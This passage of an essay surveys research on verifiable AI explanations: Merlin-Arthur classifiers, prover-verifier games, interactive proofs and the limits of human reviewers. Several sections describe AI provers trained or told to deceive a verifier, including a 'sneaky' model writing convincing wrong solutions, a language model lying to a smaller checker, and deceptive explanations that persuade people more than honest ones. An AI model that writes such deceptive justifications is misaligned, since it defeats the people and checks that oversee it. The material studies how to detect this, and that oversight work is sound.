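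Commitments could also help a verifier that has real records to test. For each record the verifier draws from a region, the bank could prove in zero knowledge what the committed model decides. The verifier would then get the model's true outputs on natural inputs without seeing the model, but it would still have to find enough people in the region.

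## What checkable explanations cost in accuracy

Checking a loan rule, an attribution score or a local explanation doesn't change the classifier, so it can't make the classifier's decisions worse. A Merlin-Arthur classifier can lose accuracy because Arthur has to decide from a small selection of evidence and allow for the possibility that Morgana sent it. In the census experiment, accuracy fell when Merlin hid the field that determined the answer, but it can also fall when Merlin is free to show anything.

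### A diagnosis from two symptoms

Suppose people are ill if they have at least three of five symptoms, and all 32 combinations of symptoms are equally common. Sixteen combinations then count as ill and 16 as healthy. An ordinary classifier that uses all five symptoms is always right.

Arthur is also always right if Merlin can show him three symptoms. For an ill patient, Merlin shows three that are present, and for a healthy patient three that are absent. Morgana can't fool Arthur, because no healthy patient has three symptoms for her to show.

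If Merlin can show only two symptoms, Arthur doesn't learn whether the patient has a third. Each pair of symptoms occurs in seven of the 16 ill combinations and one of the 16 healthy ones. Arthur can choose which of the ten pairs to accept as evidence of illness and answer "don't know" to the rest.

| Symptoms shown | What Arthur accepts | Completeness | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | any three | 100% | 0% |
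| 2 | all ten pairs | 100% | 63% |
| 2 | four well-chosen pairs | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | two pairs with no symptom in common | 75% | 13% |
| 2 | one pair | 44% | 6% |

The same figures apply to pairs of absent symptoms as evidence of health. If the soundness error must be at most 10 per cent, Arthur can accept only one pair of each kind and has to answer "don't know" for 56 per cent of patients.

If Arthur could trust Merlin, he could diagnose every patient correctly from a single symptom. Merlin would show him a present symptom for each ill patient and an absent one for each healthy patient. But much of that accuracy would come from Merlin cheating by using his choice of symptom to signal the diagnosis, a code that Morgana would break.

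Training can reduce accuracy further. All three networks change during training, so runs that start from different random weights can reach very different accuracy.

### From pixels to concepts

One pixel reveals much less about a photograph than one symptom does about a patient. Arthur already abstained often on small masks of handwritten digits, and Turan and colleagues found much larger losses on photographs. Their Neural Concept Verifier lets the provers select concepts instead of pixels:

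1. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, compares the photograph with 10,000 common one- and two-word phrases, such as "fedora" or "wooden". Each phrase gets a similarity score.
2. Merlin and Morgana each see all 10,000 scores and select 32.
3. Arthur, a small neural network, sees the selected scores, with all the others set to zero. He names a class or answers "don't know".

For computer-generated scenes, a different network learns without labels to split the picture into objects and encode their properties. Merlin then shows 12 of 64 codes, which have no names unless a person supplies them.

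Turan and colleagues tested the system on three collections of photographs. CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes, and COCOLogic has classes defined by logical rules about what a picture contains. They also used CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, two collections of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, where a class might require a small cube and a small metal sphere.

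They compared the system with ResNet, a standard image classifier, and with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that uses pixels. They also tried concept bottleneck models, which classify from concepts without any provers. The linear version just adds up weighted concept scores, so it can't learn a rule such as "exactly one blue shape". (The paper also gives "three out of five symptoms" as a rule that a linear classifier can't capture, but adding up the symptoms is enough for that one.)

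The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each system classified correctly, except in the last row.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.5 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Merlin-Arthur on pixels | 15.3 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 96.6 | 97.6 |
| Concept bottleneck, linear | 75.4 | 68.6 | 58.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Concept bottleneck, nonlinear | 79.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
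| Arthur's network with all concepts, no provers | 86.0 | 77.1 | 81.4 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 83.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Its soundness error | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

Using concepts instead of pixel masks recovers all the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, and about three-quarters of it on ImageNet. The comparison favors concepts, though, because the pixel version could show only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 picture and 1,000 of about 50,000 in an ImageNet picture. CLIP computes every concept score from the whole picture, so 32 scores can contain far more information than 32 pixels.

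CLIP is also the reason the system can beat ResNet even though using the provers lowers its accuracy. The fairest comparison is with Arthur's own network when it sees all 10,000 scores. Compared with that network, the game's accuracy is 2.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 and 10 points lower on ImageNet. It is no lower on the computer-generated scenes, where 12 codes are enough. On COCOLogic it is 6 points lower, but the two figures may not be comparable, since the lower one gives every class equal weight and the higher one may not.

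### Where the accuracy goes

A larger budget recovers some of the loss:

| Concepts shown | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | all 10,000, no provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet | 56.0 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 77.1 |

The CIFAR-100 figure for eight concepts is an average over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Nine runs near 78 per cent and one near 7 would produce that average and spread. The standard deviation on the training pictures was under 3 points, so a developer who checked only those results would not have noticed a failed run.

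Training Arthur to resist Morgana seems to have lowered accuracy very little. Completeness hardly changed when Turan and colleagues varied γ, the weight given to Morgana's loss in Arthur's training, from 0 to 0.5. At γ = 0, Morgana could lead Arthur to a wrong class on 62 per cent of CIFAR-100 pictures and 90 per cent of ImageNet pictures, but she almost never could at any of the positive weights tested. Most of the lost accuracy must therefore come from the small budget or from the difficulty of training provers to select well.

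Photographs may contain plenty of strong evidence, unlike the patients with five symptoms. Morgana may also have been too weak. On ImageNet, Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur 33 per cent of the time, while Morgana gets a wrong one only 0.06 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as in the census experiment, either Arthur answers "don't know" in nearly all of Merlin's failures, or Morgana is missing deceptive selections that Merlin finds by accident. An auditor can tell which by counting how often Arthur abstains on Merlin's evidence.

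### Planted shortcuts

Giving up some accuracy on familiar data can be worthwhile if the classifier then does better on new data. The CLEVR-Hans scenes were made to test this. In the training pictures, an irrelevant property goes with a class, so that, for example, grey cubes indicate one class. In the test pictures it doesn't. Turan and colleagues also mixed some clean pictures, without the shortcut, into the training data. These are the percentages of clean test pictures that each model got right:

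| Clean share of training data | CLEVR-Hans3, nonlinear bottleneck | CLEVR-Hans3, Neural Concept Verifier | CLEVR-Hans7, nonlinear bottleneck | CLEVR-Hans7, Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 96.1 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| 20% | 98.1 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

With no clean pictures, the provers helped on one collection and hurt slightly on the other, although they are described in the paper's text as giving the best result on both. With 1 per cent clean pictures, or 105 of them, they helped on both. This fits how the game works, because Morgana can use grey cubes to fool Arthur only if some pictures from other classes contain them.

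### What a concept score measures

The game tests how Arthur uses the scores, but not whether each score measures the concept it is named after. CLIP stays frozen throughout, and nothing in the game prevents its "fedora" score from responding to a saddle or a desert background. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits CLIP's biases, and that concepts extracted this way can differ from what experts mean by the same words.

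For ImageNet's "cowboy hat" class, Merlin most often selected "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots", which all make sense. For "candle", the top five included "yen", which seems unrelated. These classes were chosen as clear examples, and the paper says the selected concepts are not equally meaningful for all 1,000 classes. Some concepts, such as "candle" and "crate", are also class names, so CLIP may have done most of the classifying before the game starts.

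Merlin may select a concept that is absent from the picture. Merlin sends the concept's score along with its name, and a low score for "fedora" could be good evidence that the picture does not show a hat. A person who sees only the names would take "fedora" as evidence that it does.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all the trained games so far, the verifier receives one piece of evidence and decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tested whether a verifier does better if it can ask questions, as in the original interactive proofs, or if it has a second prover to consult. They trained neural networks to follow several protocols on two tasks:

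| Protocol | Provers | Can the verifier ask questions? | Graphs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | one | no | no gain | small gain |
| Merlin-Arthur | a helper and a deceiver | no | – | small gain |
| Debate | two opponents | yes | no gain | small gain |
| One prover, questioned | one | yes | large gain | about 11% |
| Two provers, questioned separately | two with the same goal | yes | no gain | about 11% |

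In the first task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of 7 to 11 points were isomorphic. Its network was too shallow to tell the graphs in some pairs apart unaided. When it could question a single prover, it learned to recognise nearly all isomorphic pairs. One simple method is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier can't do this if the prover sends only a single message. It can with two provers, but Hammond and Adam-Day think the method is harder to learn in that case.

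The second task was to decide whether a short Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, which typically changed about seven characters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was used for the provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Both models were trained on their own successful conversations. The gains in the table are relative to a verifier trained to judge the code alone.

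A second prover didn't raise average accuracy above what one prover achieved, but it did reduce repeated errors. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times, and the number of programs that the verifier misjudged every time was lowest when it questioned two provers separately. Complexity theory also gives a reason to prefer this protocol, because a verifier can check far more kinds of statement by cross-examining two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

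It is less clear whether more rounds help. The two best protocols on code allowed questions, but so did debate, and no experiment varied only the number of rounds.

Debate trained poorly partly because the verifier tended to reject programs from the start, and learning only from its correct verdicts strengthened that bias. The prover arguing for rejection also had an easier task, because one bug is enough to justify rejecting a program. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the right answers during training, debate improved and the verifier working alone improved a lot. The average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, so part of the 11 per cent gain came from comparing them with a badly trained baseline.

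### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much accuracy language models lose when they are trained to write checkable solutions to school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually made little sense to a reader. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

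They then trained the model together with a verifier that had about a thousandth of its computing power:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats.

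As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as people had with the model's solutions before this training. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

OpenAI reported that the model trained to give checkable explanations improved only half as much in accuracy as the model trained purely for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent respectively, which would put the starting accuracy near 40 per cent.

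The verifier's size also mattered. Training with a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small model may be unable to check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

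### Separating the answer from the proof

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss in accuracy might be avoidable. Their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, and text that helps a model find an answer may not present that answer well. They proposed having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver for accuracy and then leave it unchanged. A translator learns to turn its solutions into proofs that convince a small verifier, and incurs a penalty if it changes the final answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, tries to make the verifier accept a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

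| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The models were small and already old in 2026. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the proofs easier to check. They point out that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor result.

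The 56.9 per cent of answers that are correct include some that the verifier would reject. The translator also has to write up the 43 per cent that the solver gets wrong, so a user still needs the verifier or another check to filter them out.

The proof of a mathematical answer need not reflect how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legible solutions, which let a reader check the answer, from explanations of how the model reached it. The program checks in Hammond and Adam-Day's second task also belong with legible solutions, since they concern whether the code works, not how it was written.

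An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what the decision was based on. A bank could keep its accurate model and train a translator to write a convincing justification for each refusal, without losing accuracy. But the translator could then cite debt when the model had based the refusal on a postcode. Arthur, the verifier, can't base a decision on hidden evidence in this way because he sees only the evidence he is shown, but this restriction also makes him less accurate.

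## When the verifier is a person

A protocol can convince a refused applicant with a well-written justification without teaching her how the bank's model treats people like her. The standard soundness proofs also assume a verifier that carries out every check correctly, but people misread files and get tired.

### Being convinced and understanding

In the graph protocol, an honest verifier knows the right reply before the prover sends it, because the reply is just the result of the verifier's own coin toss. The verifier could have written out the whole conversation alone, so the replies convince it that the claim is true but give it no other information. Zero-knowledge proofs in general work this way.

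A person can learn almost nothing from features that are strong evidence for a class. Suppose Merlin selects 40 scattered pixels from a handwritten 4, and that combination of values occurs only in pictures of 4s. The evidence has perfect precision, which an auditor can confirm by counting, but a person looking at the pixels learns nothing that would help with the next picture.

An explanation therefore has to help a person with cases it didn't mention. An applicant who understands the debt rule can predict that her brother, with a debt ratio of 0.7, will probably be refused too. If the bank has also made a claim about applicants with lower debts, she can work out how much she would have to pay off. Researchers can easily test this kind of understanding by giving people new files, with and without the explanation, and counting how many of the model's decisions they predict correctly.

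An explanation can also help people understand a model without making them more likely to agree with it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite an experiment in which written stories about a model's reasoning greatly improved people's understanding of it but had no effect on whether their decisions matched the model's.

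For many purposes, a user only needs to be convinced that a claim is true. Zhang and colleagues defend "verifiability without transparency", in which a user decides whether to accept a language model's claim by checking its consequences or its supporting argument, without seeing inside the model. For example, a conference organiser wants a schedule without conflicts and doesn't need to know how the model produced it. The model's account of how it did so might also be false, since a language model's description of its own reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Checking the schedule against fixed records works whether or not the model is honest.

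Mathematicians have a similar reason to accept being convinced that a proof is correct without understanding it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and might still miss it. Ten papers a year with computer-checked proofs would be more useful. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats computer checking and reconstruction by human readers as separate grounds for confidence, because a program can confirm a proof that nobody has worked through.

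Somebody still has to make sure the program checked the right statement. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into a formal language and reviewed the results. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them.

The argument for verifiability without transparency is weaker for the refused applicant. A regulator may need to know only that the debt rule holds, but the applicant wants to know what to change, and perhaps whether her sex played a part. The organiser needs only to check the schedule's consequences, but checking the debt rule answers neither of the applicant's questions.

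### Reviews by someone who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to a verifier who sometimes gets a check wrong. Let q be the false-pass bound for a check carried out correctly. Let c be the person's execution reliability, a lower bound on the probability that they carry out the check correctly, whatever the prover replies.

A false claim fails the round if two things happen. The person does the check properly, which has probability at least c, and the proper check exposes the claim, which then has probability at least 1 − q. The claim therefore fails with probability at least c(1 − q), and passes with probability at most

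1 − c(1 − q).

This allows for the worst case, in which the false claim passes every botched check. If q and c are both 0.9, the bound rises from 0.9 to 0.91, and the verifier needs 32 passes instead of 29 to reduce the soundness error to 5 per cent. The running evidence value is calculated as before, with this larger bound in place of q.

The effect on true claims is much worse. A true claim is sure to pass a round if the prover gives an adequate answer, with probability at least a, and the person checks it correctly. One failure ends the review, so over n rounds the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least

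a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ.

Even if the prover always answers adequately, a person who gets each check right nine times in ten will complete 32 checks without a mistake only 3.4 per cent of the time. A true claim may be accepted more often than that, because a careless check can still pass it by luck, but this is not guaranteed.

Each extra round lowers the chance of accepting a false claim, but also the chance of accepting a true one. The limit on accepting false claims therefore sets a minimum number of rounds, and the limit on rejecting true ones sets a maximum. In Zhang and colleagues' example, q is 0.2, the prover always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 0.985 and drops by 0.001 each round because of fatigue. The review must accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and at least 80 per cent of true ones.

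| Rounds | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | no |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | yes |
| 11 | 1 in 21 million | 80.1% | yes |
| 12 | 1 in 95 million | 78.0% | no |

Any length from 2 to 11 rounds is acceptable. All the inputs, including the rate at which the person tires, are invented for illustration. In a second example, the person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the rounds, so a longer review also makes each check less careful. Raising the effort from 20 units to 180 raises the longest acceptable review from 4 rounds to 10, but the shortest stays at 2.

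If no conversation length meets both targets, the verifier needs a better check or a better tool, because a longer conversation makes true claims more likely to be rejected.

Mistakes also disrupt reviews that count failures instead of rejecting at the first one. The loan verifier accepted the debt rule if it found at most 5 approvals in 100 draws. If a clerk replaces the program that reads the files, and misreads one in ten in either direction, an honest bank with 2 per cent of exceptions will seem to have 11.6 per cent, because most of the apparent exceptions are misread refusals. The clerk will accept the true claim only about 2 per cent of the time. A verifier who knows the clerk's error rate can raise the threshold, but then has to distinguish 11.6 per cent from 18, which takes many more files than distinguishing 2 from 10.

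The requirement that c hold "whatever the prover has replied" is strict. A prover can give accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to compare with the records, such as times in three different time zones. An average success rate measured on clearly written answers therefore doesn't justify a value for c, and neither does an average over many people if the reviewer in question is tired.

### A schedule that takes too long, and small checks that work

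The 100 requirements in the schedule example come from a conference with only ten sessions. Each session has one availability check, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two checks, one for shared rooms and one for shared speakers. As noted earlier, an organiser who is right nine times in ten needs 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if only a fifth of the questions are random. Zhang and colleagues assume that the organiser has time for 20 checks. After 20 passes, the evidence value has risen from 1 to about 1.2, or to 1.04 with the mixed questions. Acceptance requires a value of 20, so the organiser will reject every schedule, good or bad.

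More time wouldn't help this organiser. To have an 80 per cent chance of completing about 300 random checks without a slip, a person must average no more than one mistake in about 1,350 checks. Going through the whole list once is easier because it takes only 100 checks, so one mistake in about 450 gives the same chance. It also catches any conflict that the person reads correctly.

Random checks do much better on a claim about matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose a language model multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B, and claims that the product is C. A method that Freivalds published in 1977 tests this without multiplying A by B:

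1. The verifier draws a random list t of twenty 0s and 1s.
2. It multiplies B by t and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by t and compares the two answers.

If C is right, the two answers always match. A wrong C has at least one wrong entry, which is multiplied by some position in t. With the other positions held fixed, changing that position from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the answers by the size of the error, so the answers can match for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore fails the check at least half the time.

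Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication that takes the same total effort. The targets are a false acceptance rate of at most 5 per cent and a true acceptance rate of at least 90 per cent.

| | Five small checks | One full multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong product passes a check done correctly | at most 1/2 (proved) | never (proved) |
| Prover answers adequately | 0.99 per check (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
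| Person does the check correctly | about 0.99 per check (assumed) | 0.938 (assumed) |
| Wrong product accepted, at most | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Right product accepted, at least | 91.1% | 93.8% |

The small checks meet both targets. The full multiplication would be perfect if done without mistakes, but it misses the first target. Using one small check fewer or one more would also miss a target, since four would allow a false acceptance rate of 6.5 per cent and six would lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for right products below 90 per cent.

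The result depends on the assumed reliabilities, which come from a formula in which effort and expertise raise reliability and "cognitive load", meaning how much a person must read and keep in mind, lowers it. The assumed load is 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small check. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, it would meet both targets too, with bounds of 3.4 and 96.6 per cent. The number of calculations hardly justifies so large a difference in load, because the five small checks together need 11,700 additions and multiplications and the full multiplication needs 15,600. A calculating tool does the arithmetic in both cases, so reliability depends on how often people enter or compare something wrongly, which nobody has measured for this task.

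(The matrix test doesn't need a conversation either. A verifier can run it alone on a product that the model submitted earlier. It demonstrates the value of small checks, and leaves open whether questioning the model adds anything.)

### Language models in the verifier's place

Zhang and colleagues report simulations with no human subjects, in which a second language model plays the verifier. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into a few separate claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

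The researchers used two sets of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is harder and covers many academic subjects, and they used 513 of its multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
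| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

A sixth pair, Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 40 per cent of the HLE questions right, but its records don't show which answers changed.

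On GPQA, the first two verifiers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. The third had only eight wrong answers to judge. On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so only 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 20 per cent of all the answers. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't judge at all. A human reviewer outside their own field could easily do the same.

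Stricter questioning helped somewhat. When Haiku was instructed to issue at least one challenge before accepting anything, it accepted 65 per cent of Sonnet's GPQA answers instead of 77, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 84 to 90 per cent. Sampling eight answers per question from Sonnet and keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed did about as well without any questioning. It retained 72 per cent of the questions, with 91.5 per cent right, but took more calls to the model. The figures for this pair also differ between the two papers. In the later one, Haiku accepts only 55 per cent of the answers, and 93.5 per cent of those are right.

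The two tests with a lying prover, described earlier, come closer to measuring soundness. In both, Sonnet lied about GPQA questions and Haiku was the verifier. Haiku accepted 6.1 per cent of the wrong answers in one test and 9.1 per cent in the other, where Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model, but this difference could be due to chance. Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often, 15 per cent of the time, probably because those mistakes were on the hardest questions, while the deliberate lies were on easy ones as well.

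Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out the audits of the translated theorems. Using stronger models might make the verifier harder to fool or the prover better at fooling it.

None of these percentages can serve as c or q for a human reviewer. The verifier model had no prescribed checks or evidence threshold, and it could accept an answer without asking anything. A model also doesn't tire over 12 rounds or have to answer for a bad decision. A soundness bound has to cover many more lying strategies than the two used here.

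### What people catch

The best direct evidence on step-by-step checking comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long, and asked whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats.

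| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time, with colours | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple program code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students also took slightly less time with the diagram, 58 seconds a problem instead of 65, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better presentation made people more reliable without taking more of their time, which supports the idea behind small checks. However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than any of the four groups. The experiment measures how well people find mistakes but hardly tests how often they reject a correct solution, so it covers only half of what the product for true claims requires.

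The accuracy is also discouraging, because these were university students working without a time limit on problems meant for children. If a review needed five such judgements and each was right 85.6 per cent of the time, all five would be right less than half the time. The figure isn't a direct estimate of c, since a whole solution is more to check than one entry in a schedule, but it is well below the 99 per cent in the matrix example.

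People miss some kinds of error far more than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation and a model's argument about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some arguments were sound, and they had altered others to contain one error. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

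| Argument | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| With an important step left out | 39.4% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5 per cent of readers reported errors in sound arguments, the share who actually noticed an omission may be nearer a quarter. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict about as much as those who had read a sound argument. A confident tone reduced the share who reported an error to 40.5 per cent, from 50.4 per cent with a hedged tone.

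A bank can most naturally mislead an applicant by omission, for example by truthfully citing her debts but leaving out her postcode. Omissions were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined arguments that six models had written without interference. A reader has to notice that something is missing. A verifier with its own complete list of requirements is better placed to catch omissions, because it asks for each item by name and counts a missing one as a failure.

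Telling the checker what kinds of error to look for may help. Models given the same task found 31 per cent of the omissions when asked a general question and 79 per cent when given a list of error types, with no increase in false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions raised this to 90 per cent, but the models then objected to half of the sound arguments. Park and colleagues did not try these instructions on people.

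Persuasive explanations cause a different problem by making people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of their 125 participants to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

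| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues favour showing both sides, the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent is about seven judgements, which could easily be chance. Showing the full reasoning led to just as many correct judgements overall, because people accepted more of the right answers. Every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, so the soundness error for all these formats is far higher than that of a proper protocol.

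The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, knowing only the answer it had to defend, so these arguments didn't describe how the AI had reached that answer.

Marusich and colleagues tested explanations of classifications much like the bank's. Each of 320 participants saw 20 records and predicted either whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on participants' accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation. This increase was at least as large for wrong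 predictions as for right ones, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which deliberately false explanations of misinformation were more persuasive than honest explanations. People also reject correct suggestions from AI systems. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had first chosen correctly switched to the AI's wrong suggestion about a third of the time, which is a failure of soundness. Those who had first chosen wrongly rejected its correct suggestion about half the time, which is a failure of completeness.

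Experts also have trouble. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), at least two specialists refereed each of 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten research problems in mathematics. They often complained that a solution gave the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step, which is again an omission. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses these reports to test automatic checkers. It excludes one system's solutions and every solution on which the referees disagreed, which leaves only 16. Since each system attempted at most ten problems, the referees must have disagreed about 13 or 14 of the 29 or 30 solutions from the other three.

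Splitting the work among reviewers doesn't automatically solve this. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable. A step in an argument is often harder to judge on its own than a pair of times in a schedule, because whether the step is acceptable depends on what the other steps assume.

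Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether small checks and questioning help people review claims. Three groups would review the same claims with the same tools and total time. The first would check each claim as a whole, the second would make small checks with all the evidence provided, and the third would make the same small checks but have to ask the model for each piece of evidence. Comparing the first two groups would measure the benefit of dividing the work, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of asking. The researchers would record each check separately so that, when someone rejected a true claim, they could tell whether the model had failed to supply usable evidence or the person had misread it.
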